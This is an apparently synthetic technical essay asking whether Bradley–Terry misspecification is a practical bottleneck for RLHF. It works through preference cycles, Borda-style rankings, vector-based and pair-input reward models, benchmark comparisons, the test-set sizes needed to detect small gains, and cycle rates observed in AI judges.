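# Is Bradley–Terry misspecification a practical bottleneck for RLHF?

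## What the Bradley–Terry model assumes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on a signal learned from human judgments of its outputs. Usually, an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Reinforcement learning, however, needs a number for each response, and the Bradley–Terry model is the usual way to get those numbers from the comparisons. Ernst Zermelo described the model in the 1920s for rating chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023).

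The Bradley–Terry model (BT) gives each response a single score and assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between the two scores. Real preferences do not follow this rule exactly. Whether the mismatch causes problems in practice depends on what BT training does with preferences that BT cannot represent.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

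Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe the standard pipeline in three stages. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations of good answers. They then collect comparisons and fit a reward model, a network that gives each response to a prompt one number. Finally they use reinforcement learning to train the language model, which in this role goes by the name "policy", to produce responses with high reward. This last stage includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting point:

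maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is a response sampled from the policy π, and π_ref is the model before reinforcement learning. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Multiplying each response's probability under π_ref by exp(r/β), then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one, gives the best policy under this objective. Small errors in the reward can therefore cause large changes in what the policy writes. For example, at β = 0.1, a response whose reward is 0.3 higher than another's becomes about 20 times more likely relative to it than under π_ref.

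The reward model itself rests on the BT formula:

P(A preferred to B | x) = sigmoid( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF, calls this the most common kind of reward model and derives its training loss. Write down the probability that the formula assigns to the choice the annotator actually made, and take the negative logarithm:

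loss = −log sigmoid( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

Training minimizes the average of this loss over all comparisons. The loss is log 2, about 0.693, when the two scores are equal, and it falls towards zero as the chosen response's score rises above the rejected one's. The implementation is a language model with a linear layer on top that outputs one number, plus a one-line loss function.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so that constant can differ from prompt to prompt, and comparing scores across prompts doesn't show which response is better. This does no harm in training, because the constant drops out when the policy's probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Doubling every score, however, makes the predicted preferences more lopsided.

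Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on comparisons. DPO still relies on BT. As Raheja and Pochhi point out, it puts the policy's own log-probabilities into the BT formula in place of the reward, so it also converts pairs to single scores.

### What a single score rules out

A BT model gives each response a single numerical score, so it cannot represent a cycle, where annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes this restriction in terms of free parameters. Among n responses there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, each of which could have its own preference probability, but BT has only n−1 adjustable numbers. Three responses have 3 pair probabilities and 2 adjustable numbers, while sixteen have 120 and 15. General preference models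 lift the restriction. One of them, GPM, gives each response a vector instead of a number.

Beyond an ordering, BT also assumes that log-odds add, a condition that Hamilton and colleagues trace to a 1955 paper by I. J. Good. If annotators prefer A to B 70% of the time, the odds are 7 to 3. If they also prefer B to C 70% of the time, BT multiplies the odds, 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, and predicts that they prefer A to C 49/58 of the time, or about 84.5%. If the true figure is 75%, BT is misspecified even though it orders A, B and C correctly.

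A looser condition, strong stochastic transitivity, requires only that if A is preferred to B and B to C, A's advantage over C is at least as large as the larger of the other two advantages. BT implies this condition, as do related models that replace the sigmoid with another curve, such as the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which uses the normal distribution. Hamilton and colleagues note that BT and Thurstone–Mosteller usually give very similar fits. Changing the curve is thus unlikely to help much with preferences that violate the condition.

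The remaining assumption is that the score depends only on the prompt and the response, not on who is judging. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the annotator's choice but is not given to the reward model. This includes the annotator's identity and the instruction they were following. In the public HH-RLHF dataset, some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but a reward model trained on the combined data isn't given which criterion each rater used.

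Pooling can break BT even if every individual annotator obeys it perfectly. Suppose half of the annotators prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, which under BT makes A over C about 0.988, while the other half are indifferent among all three. The pooled rates are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.744. BT needs the last of these to be 0.845. (With other mixtures the pooled preferences can even form a cycle.)

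### Misspecification and the other ways to be wrong

A reward model can misjudge a pair of responses for several reasons, only some of which are due to BT. Misspecification is the gap between the true choice probabilities and the best BT fit that remains even with unlimited data.

Label noise is a separate issue from misspecification. BT allows for inconsistent annotators, so it can describe a preference of 70% rather than 100%. Accidental mislabels do distort the model's fit a little. Take the BT triple from above, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.845, and suppose annotators press the wrong button on 10% of comparisons. The observed rates become 0.66, 0.66 and 0.776, but under BT, two rates of 0.66 imply 0.790. The mismatch is about one and a half percentage points. The order of the responses doesn't change, because the mislabels pull every rate towards one half in the same proportion.

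Too little data also produces wrong scores, even when BT is correct. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, study public leaderboards where users vote between the outputs of two language models and BT turns the votes into a ranking. They prove that even if voters follow BT exactly, a developer with a reasonable chance of winning can gain by entering several copies of the same model, since each copy gets its own random draw of votes and the developer benefits from the luckiest one. They cite an earlier experiment in which researchers entered identical copies on the Arena leaderboard and one landed several places above another. More votes would fix this problem but not misspecification.

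The network and its training data also limit a reward model, which has to generalize to prompts and responses outside that data, including whatever the policy starts writing during its own training. Raheja and Pochhi list this approximation separately from the conversion of pairs into scores. A richer preference model on the same backbone would face the same difficulty.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives some sense of the size of these other errors. The researchers trained a linear reward head on frozen features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, separately on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets, and tested each head on the same UltraFeedback comparisons. Pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model ranks the preferred response higher, ranged from 74.0% after training on HH-RLHF, which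 leans towards safety, to 82.2% after training on UltraFeedback itself. A single reward model had labelled the test set, so a model that gives each response one score could in principle have matched every label. The eight-point spread therefore seems to come from differences in the training comparisons rather than from BT.

### What BT training converges to

Pukdee and colleagues also work out exactly what BT training finds when no set of scores fits. They start from the data: prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. The data determine a true choice probability for every pair that appears, and also a comparison distribution, which records how often each pair goes before annotators regardless of who wins. They prove that the expected BT loss equals

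constant + Z · average over compared pairs of KL( true choice probability ‖ BT choice probability )

where the pairs follow the comparison distribution, and neither the constant nor the scaling factor Z depends on the scores. The KL term here compares two weighted coins, one with the true preference rate and one with the rate that BT predicts.

Minimizing the loss therefore finds the BT preference probabilities closest in KL divergence to the true ones, which statisticians call a projection onto the BT family. If some set of scores reproduces the true probabilities, training with enough data and a flexible enough network will recover those probabilities. If none does, the remaining KL divergence is the misspecification. How this error is spread across pairs depends on which comparisons developers chose, because the fit weights each pair by how often it appears. A pair that never appears has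 no weight, so BT's prediction for it is extrapolation.

The researchers tested this on synthetic data with 16 items whose true scores they knew. In one version the preferences followed BT. In the other they perturbed the preferences to violate BT while keeping the same best-fitting scores. As the training set grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores approached the same target in both versions. The average error in predicted preference probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points where BT held, and from 10.2 to 6.6 where it did not. The experiment demonstrates the mechanism, but it doesn't show how large the leftover error is for real annotators, because the researchers chose the size of the perturbation.

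The same paper gives a condition for BT to be exact. For each prompt, take any two responses y and y′ that annotators compare, and divide the frequency of "y chosen, y′ rejected" by the frequency of the reverse. BT holds if and only if this ratio equals h(y)/h(y′) for some positive function h of a single response, and the BT score is then log h. One way to guarantee this is to draw the chosen and rejected responses independently of each other given the prompt. The score of a response is then the logarithm of its frequency among chosen responses divided by its frequency among rejected ones. Developers who generate good responses with one model and bad responses with another satisfy this independence condition by construction. The paper warns about cases where somebody writes the chosen response by editing the rejected one, which makes the two dependent.

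BT can hold even when the chosen and rejected responses in a dataset are not independent. In ordinary annotation, two responses come from the same model and a person picks one. Even if that person follows BT perfectly, the chosen and rejected responses are dependent, because whether a response wins depends partly on which response it was compared with. The theorem guarantees only that some other dataset with the same preference probabilities would have independent chosen and rejected responses. A failed independence check is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't establish that BT is wrong.

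### Two small examples

Both examples rely on the fact that, at the best-fitting BT scores, each item's expected number of wins under the model equals its actual number of wins. Hamilton and colleagues present this as a classical motivation for the model.

The Bradley–Terry (BT) model cannot represent cyclic preferences. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, and each pair is compared equally often. Each response wins 70% of the time against one rival and 30% against the other, so each wins half its comparisons overall. The best BT fit therefore gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Its log loss is 0.693 per comparison, while a model that could represent the cycle would reach 0.611. Its pairwise accuracy is 50%, compared with an achievable 70%.

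A tie doesn't push the policy toward any of the three, which is arguably sensible for a perfectly symmetric cycle. The result is worse when the data are uneven. If annotators never compare C with A, BT fits the other two pairs exactly, ranks A first and C last, and predicts that annotators would choose A over C 84.5% of the time. The true rate is 30%.

The second example has no cycle. Annotators prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 90% of the time. A beats both rivals head to head, which makes it the Condorcet winner in voting theory. But under BT, the 55% and 90% rates imply that A beats C about 92% of the time. With equal comparison counts, the best fit is as follows.

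| Pair | True preference | Best BT fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| A over C | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| B over C | 0.90 | 0.78 |

Setting C's score to 0, A gets 0.96 and B gets 1.25. BT ranks B first, even though most annotators prefer A to B.

The reason is that BT ranks responses by total wins. B wins 67.5% of its comparisons on average, A 57.5% and C 25%. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in general that, with unlimited data and uniformly sampled pairs, BT training orders responses exactly by their average probability of beating the others. This average is called the Borda count, after the voting rule. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a simplified version of the proof. When all pairs appear equally often, the number of wins BT predicts for a response rises with its score. Predicted wins must equal actual wins, so the response with more wins must have the higher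 score.

The ranking of A against B thus depends on how often C appears. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, analyse a pipeline in which both responses in a pair are independent draws from one fixed distribution. They show that RLHF without any KL limit then picks the Borda winner, which is the response with the highest average win rate against that distribution. In practice, the distribution is often the outputs of an earlier version of the model. If that earlier model writes A and B equally often, B leads when C appears more than a third as often as either of them, and A leads when C appears less often than that. If C is dropped from the data, BT fits the one remaining pair exactly, with A ahead by 0.20.

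Ranking B first is not obviously an error, since B is more likely than A to beat a random response from the old model. But training changes what the policy writes. With scores like these and a weak KL penalty, the policy almost stops producing C, so the comparison that matters is A against B. BT ranks B above A because of how each did against C, a response that users will now rarely see.

This is the milder of the two failures by the usual statistical measures. The excess loss is about 0.039 per comparison, against 0.082 for the cycle. BT's pairwise accuracy is 65%, and the best possible is 68.3%. Yet here BT pushes the policy towards the response that loses the head-to-head comparison, while the symmetric cycle leaves the policy unchanged. BT's average fit is therefore a poor guide to whether it changes which response ranks first.

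### When a mismatch counts as a bottleneck

We already know that BT is false in some cases, so showing another violation is of little use to someone running a training pipeline. The misspecification is a practical bottleneck if it passes three tests.

To be a practical bottleneck, Bradley–Terry (BT) misspecification has to be measurable. On real human comparisons, a model without the BT restriction should predict held-out choices better than a BT model with the same backbone and data, by more than the variation between training runs.

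Bradley–Terry misspecification is a practical bottleneck only if removing it improves the trained policy. People, or a judge that predicts their preferences well, should prefer the outputs of a policy trained with the richer preference model to those of one trained with Bradley–Terry, when both are a similar distance from the starting model. Better prediction does not guarantee this. A model that captured the symmetric cycle would gain 20 points of accuracy, but it isn't clear how a policy could use that gain.

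The improvement also has to exceed what the same annotation budget, compute and engineering time would achieve if used for more comparisons, better coverage of the prompts that matter, or a larger reward model. The eight-point spread between training datasets in the experiment by Pukdee and colleagues suggests that these alternatives can help a lot.

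## Comparing reward models on held-out preferences

The most direct way to test whether BT limits reward models is to replace it with a model that can represent cycles. Researchers keep the base model and training comparisons the same and check whether pairwise accuracy on held-out comparisons improves.

The published results are mixed. One general model gained about seven points over BT on a small base model and about one point on a larger one. In a separate comparison, another general model did worse than BT on two of four benchmarks. The general models differ from BT in more ways than dropping its assumption, so these results are hard to interpret without knowing how the models work.

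### Models that take both responses as input

One alternative to BT is a network that takes a prompt and two responses and outputs the probability that people prefer one response to the other. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, use one for text summarization. The input contains a text, two summaries and a question about which summary is better, and training adjusts the network's predictions to match human choices. The network does not score responses individually, so its predictions can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

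With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, a pair-input model converges to the share of people who prefer one response to the other in each pair. The earlier three-response example showed that BT's target depends on how often each pair appears in the training data. Munos and colleagues point out that the pair-input model's target doesn't, but they concede that the advantage is smaller in practice, because a network trained on finite data is less accurate where it had few examples.

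*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes two drawbacks of pair-input models. First, they need more compute. Scoring 16 candidate responses takes 16 passes through a BT reward model, but comparing every pair takes 120 passes through a pair-input model. For 500 candidates, the figures are 500 and 124,750. Second, the order of the responses affects the output. Language models process text from left to right, so the network treats the first response differently from the second, and its probabilities for A over B and B over A need not add up to one. Developers shuffle the order during training to reduce the problem, but Zhang and colleagues say the outputs remain highly asymmetric. Running each pair in both orders and averaging would remove the asymmetry but double the number of passes.

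Pair-input models can also use differences between the two responses, such as different dates for the same event, while a BT reward model scores each response without access to the other. A pair-input model could therefore predict choices better than a BT model even if people followed BT exactly.

### One vector per response

Zhang and colleagues' general preference embedding model (GPM) avoids both drawbacks. Like a BT reward model, it processes each response separately, but it outputs a vector instead of a single number. A fixed formula then turns two vectors into a preference.

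In the simplest case each vector has two numbers. If A has the vector (a₁, a₂) and B has (b₁, b₂), then

score(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid( score(A, B) )

Swapping A and B flips the sign of the score, a property called skew symmetry. The two probabilities therefore always add up to one, and comparing a response with itself gives a score of zero. The paper writes the formula in matrix form, with a "skew-symmetric operator" that rotates one vector by 90 degrees before its inner product with the other.

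BT is the special case where the second number is 1 for every response and the first is the reward. The formula then gives r(A)·1 − 1·r(B) = r(A) − r(B).

If the second number can vary, cycles become possible. For example, three unit vectors spaced 120 degrees apart around a circle give a score between neighbours of sin 120°, or about 0.866, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 70% of the time. This is almost exactly the symmetric cycle that BT could only fit with three equal scores.

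The full model splits longer vectors into two-number blocks, computes the score within each block, and adds up the weighted results. A part of the network called the scale gate produces the weights, which depend only on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues suggest that different blocks could capture different qualities, such as helpfulness or style, and that the gate could give some blocks more weight for some prompts. They also prove that, for even n, vectors of length n are enough to reproduce any set of preferences among n responses.

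An extra layer on a language model produces the vector from the final hidden state, and the model rescales each vector to length one. The training loss divides the score by 0.1, a value chosen on a validation set. Without this division or the gate, scores could never exceed 1, and GPM could never predict a preference stronger than about 73%. Because of the rescaling, the trained version contains BT only approximately. When the vectors have two numbers and length one, the score depends on the sine of the angle between them, which is close to a simple difference only when that angle is small.

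GPM needs one pass per response, so 16 candidates take 16 passes, and the pairwise arithmetic afterwards takes almost no compute. Like BT, it scores each response separately, and it has no order effects, so it is a cleaner test of the BT assumption than a pair-input model. A follow-up, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), separates the transitive part of preferences from the cyclic part.

### GPM against BT on RewardBench

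Zhang and colleagues trained BT and GPM reward models on about 80,000 comparisons from the Skywork reward data, cleaned to reduce overlap with the test benchmark. They used two base models, Gemma-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the same learning rate and two passes over the data. They tested on RewardBench, a public benchmark in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse response. Its headline score is the unweighted average of its four section scores. The table shows pairwise accuracy in percent for BT and for GPM at the vector length with the best average.

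| Base model | Reward model | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | BT | 67.32 | 63.37 | 85.68 | 83.04 | 74.85 |
| Gemma-2B | GPM, length 6 | 79.61 | 75.66 | 85.27 | 88.61 | 82.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BT | 88.55 | 85.75 | 91.49 | 96.47 | 90.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPM, length 8 | 93.58 | 87.50 | 91.08 | 95.44 | 91.90 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, GPM scored 1.34 points higher than BT on average. Nearly all of this gain came from Chat, and BT did better on Safety and Reasoning. The Chat scores are all multiples of 1/358, which implies that the section has 358 comparisons, so GPM's five-point gain there amounts to 18 comparisons. Because the average weights every section equally, these 18 comparisons contribute about 1.26 of the 1.34 points.

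For the paper's ablation, the researchers trained 16 versions of GPM on Llama-3.1-8B, using four vector dimensions, with and without the scale gate, and with and without rescaling vectors to length one. Their average scores ranged from 90.18 to 91.90, a spread of 1.72 points, which is wider than the gain over BT. Three versions, all without the rescaling, scored below BT. The mean of the 16 was 91.03, less than half a point above BT.

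However, the four GPM versions with both the gate and the rescaling, which is the design the paper proposes, all beat BT, scoring between 91.37 and 91.90. The gain therefore isn't just the result of picking the best of 16 versions. The BT score is less reliable because it comes from a single training run for each base model, and luck in that run shifts all 16 comparisons at once. All 16 GPM versions beat BT on Chat and fell short of it on Reasoning. GPM may improve Chat while weakening Reasoning, or this BT run may have been unusually weak at Chat and strong at Reasoning. Repeating the BT run a few times would show which explanation is right.

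The gap on Gemma-2B is much larger and appears with every GPM version tested. All 16 scored between 80.18 and 82.29, at least five points above BT. But misspecification is unlikely to explain most of this gap, because misspecification doesn't depend on the size of the network. The two base models were trained on the same comparisons and tested on the same benchmark, yet the gap was 7.44 points on Gemma-2B and 1.34 on the other, so most of the Gemma-2B gap must come from something that changes with the base model.

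A weak BT baseline is a plausible explanation for GPM's advantage. The Gemma-2B BT model matched GPM on Safety but got only 67% on Chat, where the Llama BT model got 89%. GPM's loss divides its scores by 0.1, which makes them ten times larger and changes how fast the model learns at a given learning rate. Developers could rescale a BT model's scores the same way, but the paper lists this setting only for GPM. GPM's output layer also has more parameters, which may help a small model. A fair test would tune the learning rate and scale separately for BT, and include a model that has GPM's extra parameters but cannot represent cycles.

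### The test built from cycles

Zhang and colleagues also tested the models on data where BT must fail. They started from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI system rated responses on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three responses to the same prompt whose ratings form a cycle when the criterion can change from pair to pair. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B might beat C on helpfulness, and C might beat A on honesty. Each of these comparisons became a preference in the new data. This produced four datasets of 216 to 363 instances each, and the researchers trained Gemma-2B on them for 50 epochs.

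BT scored 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9% on the four datasets, and GPM scored 100% on all of them. The right comparison for BT is the best score any ranking could get, which is two thirds, because a model that puts A, B and C in a fixed order gets at least one of the three preferences in the cycle wrong. Three of BT's four results are within about five points of that limit, although the paper's abstract describes BT as behaving like a random guess on such data.

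GPM's perfect score confirms that it can represent cycles, as the algebra already implies. The paper describes the score as accuracy on the training dataset with different comparison pairs, so the result doesn't show that GPM can predict cycles among new responses.

The test also doesn't measure how common cycles are among human preferences. The researchers selected these triples because they form cycles, and no annotator expressed the cyclic preferences. An annotator who judges overall quality might weigh the criteria differently from pair to pair, but this would produce a cycle only if the weights shifted in particular ways. Zhang and colleagues add examples from UltraFeedback to argue that cycles can also arise without a change of criteria. A few examples show that such cycles exist, but not how often they occur, which a developer would need to know.

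### Comparisons on other benchmarks

The GPM gains come from one benchmark, and another comparison suggests that the choice of benchmark matters a lot. DeepSeek trained a BT reward model and a pair-input model, both with 27 billion parameters, as baselines for *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025). *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) lists both models' scores.

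| Benchmark | BT | Pair-input |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7 | 87.1 |
| PPE Preference | 68.3 | 65.8 |
| PPE Correctness | 66.7 | 64.8 |
| RMB | 57.9 | 58.2 |
| Average without RewardBench | 64.3 | 62.9 |

The pair-input model scored 5.4 points higher than the BT model on RewardBench and tied with it on RMB, a broader collection. It scored about two points lower on both PPE Preference, which consists of human votes between chatbot answers, and PPE Correctness, which consists of tasks with checkable answers. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* leaves RewardBench out of its preferred average because some of the benchmark's test examples are known to be in training data. The BT model has the higher average on the other three benchmarks.

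RewardBench is thus the only one of the four benchmarks where the pair-input model clearly does better, and GPM's gains also come from RewardBench. If BT's restriction generally lowered scores on human preferences by several points, the pair-input model should also have done better on PPE Preference, but it did worse. Order effects or poorer generalization could have hidden a benefit there, so this result doesn't prove that BT fits those votes well. But it makes the RewardBench gains hard to interpret as a measure of misspecification.

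*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also introduces its own general preference model, OPRM, which gives each response a probability distribution over a set of ratings instead of a single score. OPRM predicts that people prefer A to B with the probability that a rating drawn from A's distribution exceeds one drawn from B's. BT corresponds to a continuous version of this model in which every distribution has the same bell-like shape, the Gumbel. With other shapes, the model can represent weak preference cycles. For example, if A's ratings are 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, B's are 1, 6 or 8, and C's are 3, 5 or 7, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9.

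The paper reports gains of 2.9 to 7.4 points over earlier reward models. These figures can't isolate the effect of dropping BT, because the paper compares OPRM models built on Qwen2.5 with published results for models that used other base models and training data. The 32-billion-parameter OPRM also didn't beat DeepSeek's BT model on every benchmark. It scored 75.6 to the BT model's 57.9 on RMB, but 63.9 to 68.3 on PPE Preference.

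### Alternatives that keep a single score

Some studies replace the BT loss but still give each response a single score. The resulting models can't represent preference cycles either, so differences in accuracy between them and BT show how much accuracy can change for reasons unrelated to cycles.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compares BT with regression, which trains the reward model to predict annotators' numerical ratings of individual responses. The best regression model scored 93.0 on RewardBench. The best BT model trained from scratch scored 92.7, using a modified loss that accounts for how strongly annotators preferred the chosen response. Training with the regular BT loss gave 91.5. Starting from the regression model and then training with the modified BT loss gave 93.7, probably because the ratings and the comparisons contain complementary information.

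The modification to the BT loss gained 1.2 points, close to GPM's 1.34 on Llama-3.1-8B, while still giving each response a single score. To attribute a gain of this size to a richer preference model, researchers therefore need to compare that model with a BT model developed with equal care.

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) compared BT with a simpler control that ignores how responses were paired. They labeled each response as a winner or a loser, trained a classifier to predict that label from the response alone, and used the classifier's log-odds as the reward. This method ranks responses by their average win rate, as BT does when all pairs appear equally often.

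The study covered more than 12,000 setups, combining six base language models, two Anthropic datasets (one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness), several amounts of data and levels of label noise, and five random seeds. An existing reward model, rather than people, provided the preferences. For each comparison, the probability of a correct label was a sigmoid of the difference between that model's two scores, so BT was correctly specified by construction.

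Even so, the classifiers generally did better than BT. Sun and colleagues generated 500 responses to each test prompt, picked the one with the highest learned reward, and checked its score under the original reward model. BT did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but the classifiers held up better as noise increased. Misspecification can't explain why a replacement beat BT in these experiments. The methods differed in how well they learned from limited and noisy data, and the same could be true when researchers replace BT on real preferences.

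### What pairwise accuracy leaves out

Pairwise accuracy ignores how strong a preference is. A model that gives the preferred response a 51% chance of winning gets the same credit as one that gives it 99%. In the earlier case, annotators prefer A to B and B to C 70% of the time, and A to C 75% of the time. The best BT fit predicts 66%, 66% and 79%. It still ranks every pair correctly despite these errors, so its accuracy is 71.7%, the same as that of a model with the exact probabilities.

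Sun and colleagues argue that ranking responses correctly is often good enough. If developers use the reward model only to pick the best of several responses, any model that ranks them in the right order leads to the same choice, regardless of the size of the differences between their rewards.

In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the size of reward differences matters because the best policy depends on the exponential of the reward. In the example, BT puts A's score 1.33 above C's, while the 75% preference for A over C corresponds to a difference of 1.10. With a penalty strength of 0.1, this error multiplies A's probability relative to C's by about ten. Doubling every score in a reward model would change the policy even more without changing pairwise accuracy.

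For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, recommends checking calibration and downstream behaviour as well as accuracy. When a calibrated model gives responses a 70% chance of being preferred, people choose those responses about 70% of the time. A model can rank responses well without being calibrated. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) describes a related problem in models that predict events, where Bradley–Terry scores reflect how often an outcome wins comparisons instead of how often it occurs.

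Accuracy is also insensitive to some ranking errors, such as the earlier example in which BT reversed a 55% preference between the two best responses. If a model makes that error on one in ten test comparisons, its overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point.

The test data also can't reveal cycles. Sun and colleagues note that in typical alignment datasets each response appears in only one comparison. A cycle needs at least three responses, each compared with two others, so these datasets can't contain one. Whatever the labels, some set of single scores would get every comparison right. When GPM beats BT on such a test, it has generalized better from the training data. Misspecification might be the cause, if BT had to compromise between similar responses during training, but the test can't distinguish this from the effect of a better loss or a larger output layer.

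### How many comparisons a one-point gain needs

Small accuracy differences also need large test sets. Two reward models tested on the same comparisons agree on most of them, and only the comparisons that exactly one model gets right affect the difference. If such comparisons make up a share d of the test set, the number of comparisons needed to detect a gain of δ is about

N ≈ 7.85 · d / δ²

This gives an 80% chance of finding a real gain at the usual 5% significance level. The table shows the results for gains of one and two points.

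| Share that exactly one model gets right | One-point gain | Two-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,900 | 980 |
| 10% | 7,850 | 1,960 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,900 |

RewardBench has about 3,000 comparisons, and its average gives the small sections as much weight as the large ones. If BT and GPM differ on 10% of the comparisons in each section, the standard error of the difference between their averages is at least 0.6 points. GPM's gain of 1.34 points on Llama-3.1-8B is then about two standard errors, which is borderline significant before accounting for the selection of the best of four vector lengths.

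Variation between training runs adds to this uncertainty. If results from repeated runs of the same model have a standard deviation of half a point, detecting a one-point gain takes about four runs of each model, even with an unlimited test set. Sun and colleagues used five seeds for each setup.

A more direct test would measure preference probabilities instead of accuracy. Researchers could ask many annotators to compare all three pairs among three responses and check whether the log-odds add up as BT requires. If the true preferences are 70%, 70% and 75%, BT's prediction for the last pair, based on the first two, is nearly ten percentage points too high. Detecting this reliably for just one triple takes about 330 votes per pair, or roughly 1,000 in total.

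Repeated votes are much cheaper to collect from language models than from people. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven models compare the same items repeatedly across four tasks. A mixture of several BT rankings often explained the inconsistencies in the models' choices better than a single ranking. This result is relevant to reward models trained on AI labels, but it doesn't measure how far human annotators depart from BT.

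## How much error a better preference model could remove

If we know how strong people's preferences are and how often they form cycles, we can calculate the most accuracy a richer preference model could gain over the Bradley–Terry model (BT), then compare that with the gains from bigger models and better data. We can't isolate the effect of BT from the accuracy gap between two trained reward models, because that gap has several causes.

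### The accuracy ceiling

Suppose people prefer response A to response B with probability p. A model that predicts A is right a share p of the time, and a model that predicts B is right a share 1 − p of the time. The highest accuracy any model can reach on a test set is therefore

ceiling = average over pairs of max(p, 1 − p)

If every preference in the test set had a strength of 70%, a perfect model would score 70%, and no change of preference model could remove the other 30 points of error. (This assumes that the model has only the prompt and the two responses. A model that also knew who was judging could do better.)

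A model with one score per response must also put all the responses to a prompt in a single order. Wherever that order reverses a pair, accuracy on the pair falls from the larger of p and 1 − p to the smaller, a loss of |2p − 1|. Forcing a single order therefore costs

ranking loss = (sum of |2p − 1| over the pairs that the best order gets backwards) / (number of pairs)

A general preference model could recover this loss.

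BT can lose slightly more, because ranking responses by average win rate doesn't always give the best order. In the earlier example without a cycle, this lost 3.3 points. A different loss function or selection of pairs could recover them while still giving each response a single score. Any further error comes from limited data and the network's failure to generalize.

### What cycles cost

In a cycle of three responses where each preference has strength p, the best possible ranking gets exactly one of the three pairs backwards, which lowers average accuracy over the three pairs by (2p − 1)/3. If 5% of triples are cyclic and p is 0.6, the overall loss is 0.05 × 0.2/3, or about 0.3 percentage points. If 15% are cyclic and p is 0.7, it is 2 points. The table gives the loss for other values.

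| Share of triples that are cyclic | p = 0.6 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 15% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

These figures assume that annotators compare all pairs equally often and that the three preferences in a cycle are equally strong. If their strengths differ, the best order reverses the weakest preference, so p should be the strength of that preference. A cycle that contains a 51% preference therefore adds almost no error.

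The formula also assumes three responses per prompt. With more responses it gives a lower bound, because the best order of all the responses can't do better on a triple than the best order for that triple alone. For example, suppose there are five responses, each of which beats two of the others and loses to two. Half of the triples are cyclic, so the formula gives a loss of (2p − 1)/6. The best order gets three of the ten pairs backwards, so the true loss is 1.8 times as large.

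By the same formula, about 56% of triples would have to be cyclic at p = 0.7 for cycles to explain GPM's 7.4-point gain on its smaller base model.

### Cycle rates measured in AI judges

The following cycle rates all come from language models acting as judges, so they are only rough stand-ins for the rates in human preferences. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested three AI judges on long answers to questions, taking the majority of three verdicts for each comparison, and found cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) found intransitive verdicts in 10.8% of samples from the UltraFeedback dataset with Llama-3-8B as the judge, and in 7.6% with Llama-3-70B.

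Putting the extremes from Jahan and colleagues into the formula gives a loss between 0.3 points (4.7% at p = 0.6) and 2.0 points (15.3% at p = 0.7). There are two reasons to think that even this range is too high.

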